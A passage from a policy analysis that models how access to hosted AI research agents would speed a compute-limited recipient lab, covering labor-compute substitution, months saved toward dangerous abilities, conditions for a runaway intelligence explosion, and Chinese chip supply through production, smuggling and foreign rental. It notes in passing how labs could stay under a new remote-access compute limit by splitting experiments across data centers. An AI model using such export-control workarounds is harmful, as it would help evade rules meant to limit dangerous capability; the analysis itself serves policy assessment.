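The labor multiplier affects the uplift most, mainly because estimates of it differ so much. The highest estimates come from informal polls of Anthropic's staff. An assessor who trusts only values between 2.5 and 4 gets an uplift of 1.9 to 2.4, and e then affects the uplift most.

The compute shortage matters least, even though much of the policy argument is about chips. The recipient's uplift changes by only about a fifth as its compute per researcher goes from a fortieth of the provider's to the same amount. Four times the labor is a modest increase, so even a lab with few chips can use most of it. The uncertainty about how many of Anthropic's 5,000 employees do research matters even less, since a 4-fold shortage gives an uplift of 2.5 and a 20-fold shortage gives 2.3.

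If better agents multiplied labor by 20, the same range of shortages would give uplifts from 3.8 to 6.0, and establishing the recipient's chip count would then be worth considerable effort. Because this takes longer than finding an agent's price or benchmark results, it makes sense to start before agents get that good.

Several inputs can also be wrong in the same direction. The uplift is about 1.45 with ρ at −0.4, m at 2.5 and e at 1.1, but about 3.6 with ρ at 0, m at 4 and e at 3.

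### The gap between provider and recipient

The provider uses the same agents, so the recipient's uplift alone doesn't show whether the recipient is catching up. The next table gives the ratio of the provider's research output per researcher to the recipient's, starting from the tenfold shortage and with m at 4 for both.

| ρ | Without agents | With agents, e = 1 for both | With agents, e = 1.5 for both | With agents and four times the provider's compute, e = 1 |
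|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 3.3 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 8.5 |
| −0.2 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 6.1 |
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4.4 |

When σ is below 1, the agents widen the gap between the two labs because the provider has the chips to test more of what the agents propose. The gap widens a little less if the agents also make each chip more productive. When σ is 1, the agents multiply both labs' output by the same factor, so the ratio doesn't change.

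The last column is probably closer to what would happen over a year. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold (You). As Tadepalli argues, productive agents give a lab more reason to buy chips. If the provider's labor and experiment compute both quadruple, its research output quadruples whatever ρ is. The recipient, with its compute fixed, gets at most 2.3 times its old output, so the gap widens even when σ is 1. However, spending isn't the same as experiment compute, and some of the growth in Anthropic's spending went to serving customers.

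These ratios are per researcher. If the provider also has ten times as many researchers as the recipient, its total output at the middle value of ρ is about 34 times the recipient's with the agents, compared with 29 times before them.

The gap could also narrow. If the recipient alone wastes enough compute for agents to raise e to 1.5, the ratio at the middle value falls from 2.9 to 2.7. A growing gap in research output also need not widen the gap between the two labs' models. A follower that copies what the leader has published needs much less research to make the same progress, so it can stay a constant number of months behind even as its output shrinks relative to the leader's.

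### From a percentage to months

A provider that is far ahead may still have good reason to care about the recipient's pace, because some abilities are dangerous once a model has them, even if a better model exists elsewhere. For example, if the recipient's model can find and exploit flaws in the software that runs hospitals, the provider's one-year lead does not make those hospitals safer.

For a danger like this, the useful estimate is when the recipient would reach the ability. If it would need T months without access, and access makes its progress P times as fast, it would reach the ability T × (1 − 1/P) months earlier.

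| Months needed without access | P = 1.1 | P = 1.2 | P = 1.5 | P = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 12 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 24 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 11 |
| 36 | 3 | 6 | 12 | 17 |

If the training compute of the recipient with an uplift of 1.5 has stopped growing, all its progress comes from research. If progress rises in proportion to research output, P is also 1.5, and an ability that was 24 months away arrives in 16. If parallel projects duplicate one another as much as the estimates for computer vision suggest, P is only about 1.2, and the ability arrives in 20 months. With an uplift of 1.9, the central estimate, the ability arrives in about 13 months in the first case and 18 in the second.

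Even a gain of a few months can determine whether an agreement works. Suppose an agreement to supply agents lasts 18 months, and the recipient would need 20 months without them to build a model that can exploit software flaws. The two sides could then renegotiate before the recipient had the model. If the agents make progress 1.2 times as fast, the recipient has it in under 17 months, while the provider is still supplying them. Software companies might also need those extra months to fix the flaws the model would exploit.

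In other cases a larger gain does no harm. If another developer would release open weights with the same ability in month 12, it makes no difference to safety whether the recipient develops it in month 16 or month 24. If the recipient was five years from the ability, working 1.9 times as fast still leaves more than two and a half years. A limit on U alone does not distinguish these cases, so the assessor should also estimate when the recipient would have reached the ability by itself and when someone else would have supplied it.

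T is often the least certain number in this calculation, and halving it halves the months saved. The dangerous ability may improve faster or slower than the recipient's models in general, so it is better to estimate T from tests of that ability than from an overall index.

The calculation also assumes that the recipient gets the full uplift from the first day. A lab needs time to connect the agents to its code, decide what they may access and learn which work to give them. If that takes six months and progress stays at its old pace meanwhile, a recipient with a P of 1.5 reaches the 24-month ability after 18 months instead of 16. A provider could lengthen the delay by introducing access in stages, but this would also delay the benefit to the hospitals and schools that the access was meant to help.

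## Whether the gain compounds while compute stays fixed

The estimates of months saved assume that the agents speed up the recipient's research by a constant factor. But a lab keeps using the better algorithms its research produces. If a new method halves the compute that a training run needs, the same chips can do twice as many runs. Better algorithms may also let a lab that runs its own agents run more of them on each chip. An uplift of 1.9 could therefore grow without new chips. It could also shrink, because a lab that works faster uses up the easy ideas sooner.

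### The idea-production equation

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* puts these forces into one equation:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of a lab's algorithms. When A doubles, each chip does the work of two. The left side is how fast A rises, F is research output from the CES formula, and θ (theta) sets the scale.

The exponent φ (phi) represents how much harder ideas get to find as algorithms improve. If φ is 1, a constant research effort improves algorithms by the same percentage every year. If φ is 0.6, that percentage falls by about a quarter each time A doubles.

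The exponent λ accounts for crowding, or duplicated work. (It is not the λ in the AI Futures Project's equations.) With λ at 0.6, doubling research output makes algorithms improve only 52% faster.

The feedback comes through labor. In the formula L = H + aI, a is the labor that each chip supplies, and it rises in proportion to A. Better algorithms therefore provide more agents, which then improve the algorithms further.

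### When growth runs away

Whitfill and Wu asked when this loop would produce explosive growth, meaning that A keeps growing faster and, in the model, reaches infinity by a finite date. They assumed that AI can do everything a human researcher does and that the lab's chips and staff stay the same. The last column applies their conditions to a lab where φ and λ are both 0.6 and α, the weight on compute, is 0.5.

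| σ | Growth runs away if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | φ > 1 | 0.6, so no |
| 1 | φ + (1−α)λ > 1 | 0.9, so no |
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | 1.2, so yes |

When σ is below 1, fixed compute caps research output. Better algorithms keep adding agents, but eventually the new agents add nothing because chips are short, and F stops rising. If ideas also get harder to find, progress then slows. Progress can keep accelerating only if φ is above 1, so that each discovery makes the next one easier. In that case a fixed team of people would have started the acceleration without any AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

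When σ is 1, output has no ceiling, but a 1% increase in labor raises it by only about (1−α)%, where 1−α is labor's weight. When σ is above 1, labor can replace compute altogether, so once labor is abundant, output grows nearly in proportion to it, whatever its weight.

These conditions describe long-run growth, which a lab may not reach until long after an agreement ends. With ρ at −0.2, the ceiling for a lab with a tenth of the provider's compute per researcher was about 28 times its original output. Agents could speed up such a lab for years before the ceiling mattered much.

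### Experiments can get cheaper too

In Whitfill and Wu's equation, better algorithms multiply the agents but not the experiments. Forethought objects that the scarce input is experiments, not chips, because better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments. In a companion report, Forethought notes that past algorithmic improvements made experiments and training runs more efficient.

If A multiplies both K and L, then F doubles whenever A doubles, and the speed of progress depends on A^(φ+λ). The condition for runaway growth becomes φ + λ > 1, whatever the value of σ. The example lab meets this condition, with φ + λ = 1.2, even if compute and labor are strong complements.

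But for the gain to compound, the compute needed for each experiment would have to fall about as fast as the compute needed to run an agent. Most experiments involve training models, while using agents involves running them, so a method that makes one more efficient may do little for the other. If σ is below 1, whichever improves more slowly limits the overall gain.

The objection also fails for near-frontier experiments, at least as Whitfill and Wu count them. Better algorithms increase effective research compute and effective frontier training compute by the same factor, so the number of experiments doesn't change. But this applies to a lab that always trains the largest model its chips allow. A recipient that wants one ability, such as finding flaws in software, can shrink its training runs as its algorithms improve, and so run more tests close to the size it needs.

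Some algorithms need scale to be of any use. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, where T is training compute and C is the capability of the resulting model:

C = min(A, T) × T

Once A exceeds T, further discoveries add nothing until the lab gets more chips. Gundlach and colleagues found that most measured progress came from methods that help more at large scale, which is some evidence for this. But Cunningham and colleagues add that researchers may have found such methods because compute was growing and they were looking for ways to use it. A lab facing a long shortage would look for methods that suit small runs, as academic labs already do to some extent. I think this is plausible, but nobody has shown how much progress that search would produce.

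### How far fixed compute cuts the returns

Researchers often combine the two exponents into the returns to research effort, r = λ/(1−φ). If research effort grows in step with A, progress speeds up when r is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r, which range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three fields of AI. They calculate that if r stayed that high after full automation and nothing else limited progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

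Fixed compute could stop the gain from compounding. In a Cobb-Douglas formula with a compute exponent of two thirds, labor's exponent is one third, so adding agents raises research effort much less than it would if labor were the only input. Ho and Whitfill calculate that this cuts the effective returns about threefold, to between 0.4 and 0.6, and progress slows after an initial jump. For a recipient with a compute exponent of 0.5, the cut would be twofold and the range 0.6 to 0.95.

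Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) also holds compute fixed but arrives at 1.2. It gets there in several steps:

1. It starts from 1.4, an estimate for computer vision.
2. It doubles this to 2.8, because more efficient training also produces more capable models.
3. It raises the result to 4 for improvements made after the main training run.
4. It cuts the figure to 3 because compute for experiments stops growing, and to 1.7 because researchers no longer get larger machines to find new methods for.
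5. It subtracts another 0.5 because returns worsen as software improves.

The cuts in step 4 reduce the figure by a factor of 2.4, close to Ho and Whitfill's factor of three. The two calculations disagree mainly because of the increases in steps 2 and 3. Without those increases, the final figure would be about 0.6. They rest partly on toy experiments and judgment, and Forethought's range for the final figure runs from 0.4 to 3.6, so nobody can say with confidence whether a lab with fixed compute would be above or below 1.

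### Today's agents against the threshold

Cunningham and colleagues take another approach and ask how much each improvement in AI has to help research before progress can accelerate without more chips or staff. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The calculation has three parts:

1. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so the return to research is about 1.
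2. Making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient raises a model's score by about 6.5 points.
3. Each point therefore has to raise research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15%.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Anthropic's staff reported that AI had multiplied their productivity by four by spring 2026. If it had no effect in February 2025, each point raised productivity by about 9%. That is below the threshold, and the fourfold figure is an overestimate, according to the paper.

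The true figure is probably even lower, because the fourfold increase is an estimate for labor. By Redwood Research's conversion, that corresponds to only a 2.15-fold increase in research effort, or about 5% per point.

The threshold could be lower, though. The paper also lists an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year when every stage of development is counted. Using that figure in step 1 gives a return to research of 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7%. The reported productivity gain would then exceed the threshold, but the corrected 5% would not. Both gains are also averages over more than a year, and the newest models may add more per point. Chan and colleagues think gains from newer systems are likely approaching the threshold.

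Two of the paper's authors summarized an earlier version in a July note published by METR (2026). They listed several shortages that could make an acceleration fizzle out, including experiments, data and training compute, but did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They concluded that an extended and rapid acceleration can't be ruled out. That conclusion is a reason to plan for one, but it doesn't include a probability.

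### Limits on working in parallel

The exponent λ implies that doubling the number of researchers always helps by the same percentage, even when there are already millions of them. That conflicts with Trammell's argument that only a finite number can work usefully at once.

Trammell's limit rises as people develop better ways to divide and combine work, such as Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of agents. What happens after full automation depends on how fast it rises:

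- If it rises at least as fast as research effort, the usual predictions hold.
- If it rises more slowly than research effort but faster than the technology itself, growth still explodes, but later.
- If it rises only fast enough for steady exponential growth, automation may make progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

Nobody has measured which case applies to AI, but METR's NanoGPT trial gives a hint. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents' results leveled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, while returns to spending on people fell much more slowly. The trial covered one narrow task, and newer agents might keep improving their results for longer.

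More chips let a lab run more experiments at once, but they can't always shorten a single experiment, because many of its calculations have to wait for earlier ones. A recipient with few chips can run fewer experiments at once, so extra agents probably stop being useful to it sooner than they do to the provider.

The time each trip around the loop takes also matters. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this the generation time and shows that growth can't reach infinity in finite time unless the generation time shrinks rapidly toward zero. Such a decrease is unlikely because large training runs can take three months or more. Progress could still accelerate very quickly with a fixed generation time, so Ord's result doesn't rule out the outcomes a provider would worry about first.

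### What a recipient keeps

A recipient of hosted agents has only part of the feedback loop. If it finds a way to run models more cheaply, the hosted agents don't become cheaper or more numerous, because they run on the provider's model and chips. They improve when the provider updates them. If the provider does this every six months, a three-year agreement includes about six updates, and the recipient's discoveries don't make them come sooner.

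Buying more agents is a weak substitute for updating them, because tasks that only humans can do limit the labor multiplier, m, and more agents can't raise that limit. The task formula in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* implies that an update that increases the share of tasks agents can do from half to three quarters raises the limit from about 6 to 35.

A chip shortage also interrupts a slower loop, in which better AI earns money that pays for more research. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulated an economy that fully automates software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Growth became explosive within six years, partly because higher output financed further research. A recipient that can't buy chips with its extra income loses much of that effect.

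But the recipient can keep using every algorithm it finds, even if the provider cuts off the agents. Those algorithms reduce the compute its experiments need. The recipient could also use them to build its own agents, perhaps with help from distillation. Once those agents are good enough to replace the hosted ones, its discoveries will directly improve the agents doing its research.

### A three-year example

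Suppose a recipient's chips, staff and hosted agents all stay the same for three years. As before, φ and λ are 0.6, and compute and labor have equal weights in a Cobb-Douglas formula. These values give an r of 1.5, in the middle of the range that Chan and colleagues cite. Without agents, the lab's algorithms initially improve by one doubling a year. The agents raise research output 1.9-fold. After crowding, algorithms improve 1.9^0.6, or about 1.5, times as fast.

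If the gain is one-time, better algorithms don't provide more useful experiments, and progress depends on A^0.6. If it compounds, each doubling of A also doubles the number of experiments, and progress depends on A^0.9. Calling the exponent x and the initial growth rate g (0.69 without agents, 1.04 with them), algorithm quality after t years is

A = [1 + (1−x)gt]^(1/(1−x))

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
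|---|---|---|---|
| One-time, without agents | 1.8 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| One-time, with agents | 2.4 | 4.5 | 7.6 |
| Compounding, without agents | 2.0 | 3.7 | 6.6 |
| Compounding, with agents | 2.7 | 6.6 | 15 |

If the gain is one-time, the lab's algorithms after three years are 1.7 times as good as they would have been without the agents, compared with 2.3 times if the gain compounds. In both cases the agents save the same amount of time, letting the lab reach in two years what would have taken it three. This is because experiments that need less compute would have helped the lab even without the agents. The earlier formula for months saved, T × (1 − 1/P), therefore still works, provided that the estimate of T already allows for experiments coming to need less compute.

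The time saved does grow in some circumstances:

- **The provider updates the agents.** If the labor they supply doubles each year, three years of work with them covers 5.6 years of unaided progress instead of 4.5.
- **σ is below 1.** Cheaper experiments ease the recipient's shortage, so the same agents help more. With ρ at −0.2, making experiments 6.6 times as cheap raises the uplift from agents that quadruple labor from 1.9 to 2.1.
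- **The recipient runs agents that its own discoveries improve.** If such agents supply 60% of its labor, its algorithms are about 22 times as good after three years, compared with 15 for hosted agents. It starts more slowly, because the agents take up some of its chips, but pulls ahead during the second year.

Ending access doesn't undo the gain. If the provider withdrew the agents after two years in the compounding case, the recipient's algorithms would be about 12 times as good by the end of year 3, compared with 6.6 times as good if it had never had the agents. The recipient would stay a year ahead of where it would have been without them.

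### Data that would tell the two apart

After one year, the one-time and compounding cases with agents differ by only about 13%, much less than the uncertainty in any estimate of algorithmic progress. Later growth rates distinguish the cases better. Algorithms improve 2.4-fold in the first year and 1.7-fold in the third in the one-time case, compared with 2.7-fold and 2.3-fold in the compounding case.

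To see whether the gain compounds, the recipient would have to measure every few months how much compute it needs to train a model to the same standard. It should do this at several model sizes, because a method that helps only in large runs won't reduce the compute its small experiments need. It should also log how many experiments it runs per chip-hour and how often their results hold up in larger runs, to see whether experiments that use less compute are also useful.

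The assessor also needs to know how research effort changed over the same period, or gains from hiring more researchers could look like compounding. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running agents, which is the right breakdown here. If the agents are hosted, the provider already has the figure for running them.

Updates to the agents would still make the results hard to interpret, since they can speed up the recipient's research even if its own discoveries don't feed back. The provider could let a few randomly chosen teams keep using an old version. If those teams also slow down less than the one-time case predicts, the recipient's own algorithms are probably contributing. But the teams would have to keep their discoveries separate from everyone else's, and few labs would agree to that for a year.

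## How long a shortage of compute can last

The three-year example held the recipient's chip supply constant, but few recipients would leave it unchanged for that long. A recipient can make, buy or smuggle chips, rent them abroad, or divert them from serving customers. China uses all five routes, and analysts have tried to quantify most of them.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese organizations can use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, including smuggled chips and those rented abroad. A second ChinaTalk analyst independently got almost the same number by adding up workloads instead of chips. By these estimates, Chinese organizations together have only about 1.6 times as much compute as OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

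### Making chips

Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Together they would have the computing power of about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia will ship. Feith, citing the Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts Huawei's output lower, at 1–2% of US production.

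Other Chinese companies make AI chips. DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* forecasts that all Chinese companies together will ship 2.12 million high-end chips in 2026. If the other companies' chips are about as powerful as Huawei's, China's total output is around 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

Chip output depends on high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before US controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that supply to run out this year. In late November, Downing (2026) reported in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese company was making such memory in volume yet. Using only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Huawei could produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 and, under optimistic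 assumptions about new memory factories, 12 to 18 million in 2030. A shortage could therefore look stable throughout an agreement ending in 2028 but disappear if the agreement ran until 2030.

Huawei's chips are also harder to use. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them but went back to Nvidia because it couldn't complete a training run, even with engineers sent by Huawei. But a lab can still benefit from Huawei's chips if they can run its models for customers, because that frees its Nvidia chips for experiments.

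Outsiders can anticipate domestic production because memory and chip factories take years to build, and because analysts estimate output from factory capacity and from finished chips they take apart.

### Buying them legally

Legal purchases could add chips much faster, but both governments restrict them. US export conditions cap shipments of an approved chip to China and Macau at half the number shipped to US customers (Federal Register, 2026). A Chinese company can't avoid the license requirement by buying through a foreign subsidiary (*BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

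China's policy has been at least as important. Nvidia sold Chinese buyers about 220,000 H100-equivalents of its H20, a chip designed to comply with US export rules, before the US blocked sales in April 2025. The US allowed sales again in July, but China then restricted imports. In August 2026, TrendForce (2026) still considered deliveries of the more powerful H200 highly uncertain and expected domestic chips to take nearly 90% of China's high-end market that year.

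These purchases are easy to track because the seller needs a license. But two governments could change their policies in a week, and an assessor can't predict that from factory data.

### Smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. About 480,000 of them arrived in 2025, three times as many as the year before. In the largest case, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company that sent servers on to China.

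Smuggling is much harder to see than legal trade. Epoch AI guesses that investigators and journalists have found about a quarter of the diverted chips, but considers anything from 10% to 80% possible. Mismatched trade records can also hint at smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Such records appear months late and don't show which lab got the chips.

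### Renting them abroad

A Chinese lab can also rent chips in other countries and use them over the internet. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) cites an Institute for Progress estimate that rented foreign chips make up 23% of China's compute in 2026 and could reach 32% by 2027. About two thirds of the rented capacity is in Southeast Asia.

A 23% share of ChinaTalk's total would be about 640,000 H100-equivalents. That is slightly below the range of 670,000 to 9 million in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* The range is wide because cloud companies don't publish how much compute they rent to Chinese customers.

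Until November 2026, US export controls mostly covered shipments of chips and left remote use alone. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the rule that changed this on November 19. It comes from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and has several parts:

- Anyone supplying advanced chips needs a license if they know that the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, or whose ultimate parent is.
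- Compute is significant above 12 million units of total processing performance, a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The limit applies to one data center, or to several that share work as a single system.
- Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license, or they risk losing future chip supplies.
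- Advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand need a license whoever will use them, with an exemption for qualifying US-headquartered buyers.

An H100 scores about 16,000 on this scale, so the limit equals about 750 H100s. A training run like Kimi K2's, which took about 3 million chip-hours, would take more than five months on that many chips. A lab could still spread small experiments over several unconnected data centers, each below the limit. The rule therefore restricts large training runs and near-frontier experiments more than small tests.

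The effects were visible within days. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) reported that the price of renting an Nvidia B300, one of the company's newest chips, had fallen from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 by November 24, and that Asian data centers were trying to find American customers for their capacity. On December 1, Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) reported that Nvidia had told Southeast Asian partners it was temporarily suspending shipments. Nvidia was already pressing foreign cloud companies to get at least 51% of their revenue from outside China, according to *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026).

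Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The company expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing. *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) adds that Moonshot rents its training chips and prefers foreign suppliers.

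That forecast is plausible for a company that depends heavily on foreign chips. For the lab with a tenfold shortage, the uplift formula implies that losing 64% of its experiment compute would halve research output if ρ is −0.4. If ρ is 0, the loss would have to be 82%. But part of the delay between releases would come from final training runs taking longer on fewer chips, so the interval isn't a measure of research output.

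The rule also leaves some compute available. In May, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed out that BIS has few tools to restrict remote use of data centers inside the United States, because chips sold there to US companies aren't exports. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clearer authority over rented compute. A revised version has passed the House of Representatives, but IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate text defines cloud services too narrowly.

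In November, *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026) reported that lawmakers were also trying to add several chip controls to the annual defense bill. Congress was still weighing stricter controls on December 3, according to *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (The Washington Sun, 2026).

### Taking chips from customers

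The fastest way to get more compute for experiments is to reassign chips that a lab or country already has. Labs already have to choose how to divide their chips between uses. Creative Strategies' *China's AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips* reports that Moonshot nearly reached its server limit and stopped accepting new subscribers while it added capacity.

A government can redirect much more compute than a lab can. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that most of the world's AI compute is outside the leading developers, and the same is probably true within China. MiniMax's research budget is enough to rent about 8,000 chips. One percent of China's compute is 28,000 H100-equivalents, and adding that much would give a lab of MiniMax's size four and a half times its previous compute. An assessor who counts only the lab's own chips may therefore greatly overstate how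 long its shortage would last.

Such a transfer could take a few weeks, and outsiders would have trouble noticing it because the chips would stay in the same buildings and draw about the same power. The most visible signs would be changes for customers, such as slower service, higher prices or a halt to new subscriptions.

### A smaller state

A state with a few thousand chips can't make its own, but it could end its shortage by renting a fairly small number. If it had 2,000 H100-equivalents, renting 1,000 B300s for a year would more than double its compute, because each B300 is well over twice as powerful as an H100. That would cost about $63 million at the late-November price. The new limit on remote use would apply only if the renter were headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

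The November rule could even help some of these states. Garcia Herrero estimates that more than 45% of data center capacity in Malaysia and in Thailand is linked to China. If Chinese tenants leave, operators will need other customers quickly, and a local government or university could rent the space. But shipments of new chips to both countries now need a US license unless the buyer qualifies for the exemption.

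Huawei is another possible supplier. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that the company is exploring sales in Malaysia and Egypt and will start selling its next chip, the Ascend 960, in 2027. Huawei can't make enough chips to meet demand in China, but 10,000 chips would be less than 1% of its 2026 output and could greatly increase a small country's supply.

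An assessor can track China's compute by following trends in chip production and smuggling. A smaller state's compute is more likely to jump with a single contract. Outsiders will see the jump coming months in advance if the state builds a data center, but if it rents chips abroad, perhaps only the cloud company will know.

### Whether access makes a recipient want more chips

Agents raise the marginal product of compute by a factor of about 2.2 (1.9^1.2), using the central uplift of 1.9 and ρ = −0.2. According to Epoch AI, smuggled chips can resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so this increase is enough to cover that markup.

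Nobody has compared a recipient's demand for chips before and after such a deal, so the evidence is indirect. The rapid growth in compute spending at OpenAI and Anthropic is weak evidence, because some of that compute serves customers. There is better evidence that Chinese buyers respond quickly to a change in incentives. After the US blocked the H20, smugglers sold more than $1 billion worth of chips in about three months, according to a Financial Times investigation that Epoch AI cites.

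Buyers also act before a limit takes effect. Chinese firms stockpiled memory before the 2024 controls. They also sought more overseas computing power before the November rule (황, 2026, *美, 중국의 해외 AI 반도체 사용 막는다…동남아 AIDC '대출 리스크' 부상*, a Korean news report). A recipient that expects an agreement to limit its compute could do the same during the negotiations.

The counter-argument is that good hosted models make a rival model less worth building. A hospital that can use the provider's model has little reason to pay for a weaker domestic one, so domestic labs earn less and have less to spend on chips. The Carnegie Endowment suggests that the US may have left cloud access open for similar reasons. Open access preserved American companies' market share, let the US government see what Chinese companies were doing, and kept a source of leverage.

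Some evidence from the chip trade supports this. When the US lifted its restrictions on the H20 chip in July 2025, demand for smuggled chips at first appeared to fall, which suggests that some buyers prefer an adequate legal product. But China then restricted the H20 itself and kept promoting domestic chips. Creative Strategies describes China's aim as keeping its AI running even if foreign suppliers cut it off, and a foreign company can cut off access to a hosted model.

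Past access to American models hasn't stopped Chinese labs from building their own, either. The labs trained their models on the American models' answers, a technique called distillation, and The Business Times reports that stronger safeguards against it have slowed the labs' development. Access to research agents is therefore more likely to increase China's demand for chips than to reduce it. The counter-argument is stronger for a small state that could never afford a frontier model, since it gives up little by relying on someone else's.

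The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the US government and American AI companies restricting access to chips and models at the same time. If Chinese labs try harder to get chips over the next year, it will be difficult to tell which restriction caused it.

### When the chips arrive

If the recipient gets more chips, the agents it already has will make those chips more productive. For the lab in the earlier example, the agents quadruple labor, and the new chips multiply experiment compute by ten, enough to match the provider's original level. The table shows the lab's research output, with its output before either change set at 1.

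| ρ | Agents only | Chips only | Agents and chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 1.5 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| −0.2 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 6.3 |
| 0 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 5.8 |

At the middle value of ρ, the new chips add 1.9 units of output without agents and 4.4 with them. The low value of ρ gives the smallest gain while chips are scarce and the largest output once the new chips arrive. A provider that grants generous access because it believes compute and labor are strong complements therefore takes the biggest risk if the shortage ends.

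The formula also leaves out work that piles up during the shortage. Suppose a lab's chips can run 10 experiments a month. Without agents its staff prepare 12 a month, and with agents they prepare 30. After a year, the lab without agents has 24 experiments waiting and the lab with agents has 240. If both then get enough chips for 100 experiments a month, the lab without agents clears its backlog within a month and then has little use for the extra capacity. The lab with agents can keep all of its chips busy for more than three months.

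The experiments left in a backlog are worth less than those already run, because a sensible lab tests its best ideas first. Other labs may also publish some of the answers before the chips arrive. But while the lab waits, it gains code that agents have checked on tiny models, and its staff learn to direct large numbers of agents. It keeps the code and the skill even if the provider withdraws the agents on the day the chips arrive.

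Z.ai may be building up a backlog of this kind. The Business Times reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.5, designed to have roughly 3 trillion parameters, has missed its planned November release, partly because of safeguards against distillation. The new chip rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Z.ai has released GLM-5.4, which is built on a 750-billion-parameter model. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size. If that design also works in larger models, Z.ai could use it as soon as it has the chips.

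After delivery, though, new chips need power, cooling and working software before a lab can use them. DeepSeek's failed run on Huawei's chips shows how badly the software can go wrong. Agents can do much of the software work, so they may shorten this delay too.

### Rough half-lives

The half-life of the limit can mean the time the recipient takes to double its compute, since doubling halves its shortage relative to the provider's current level. The next table gives three scenarios for China, starting from 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The yearly additions are assumptions based on the estimates above, and the table ignores chips that wear out.

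| Scenario | What happens | Added per year | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tight | China loses its rented chips and buys none legally. Smuggling falls to half its 2025 rate, and a lack of foreign memory cuts domestic output to 0.8 million. | about 1 million | a little over 3 years |
| Middle | Licenses keep existing rentals going. Smuggling continues at its 2025 rate, and domestic output stays at 1.2 million. | 1.7 million | about 20 months |
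| Loose | The middle scenario, plus 1 million from legal purchases and 1 million from new rentals. | 3.7 million | about 9 months |

In the tight scenario, China needs about seven months just to replace the rented chips it loses. The half-life in this scenario could be shorter than the table shows, because memory production may grow quickly toward the end of the decade. The loose scenario could begin soon. Garcia Herrero thinks much depends on talks between the US and China before their trade truce ends on January 10, and notes that China has leverage through its control of rare earths.

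Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind their competitors. This lag could grow even as the shortage shrinks in the table, which compares the recipient's compute with a fixed amount. Even in the loose scenario, China's compute grows only 2.3-fold in the first year, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending grows three- to fourfold. Relative to a growing provider, the recipient's shortage would worsen in all three scenarios. The fixed comparison matters more for a dangerous ability, because the experiments needed to reach it don't require more compute when the provider buys more chips.

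Agents roughly double what the lab in the example gains from doubling its compute. An estimate of the lab's pace made at signing would therefore be badly out of date after one half-life, which is less than two years in the middle scenario.

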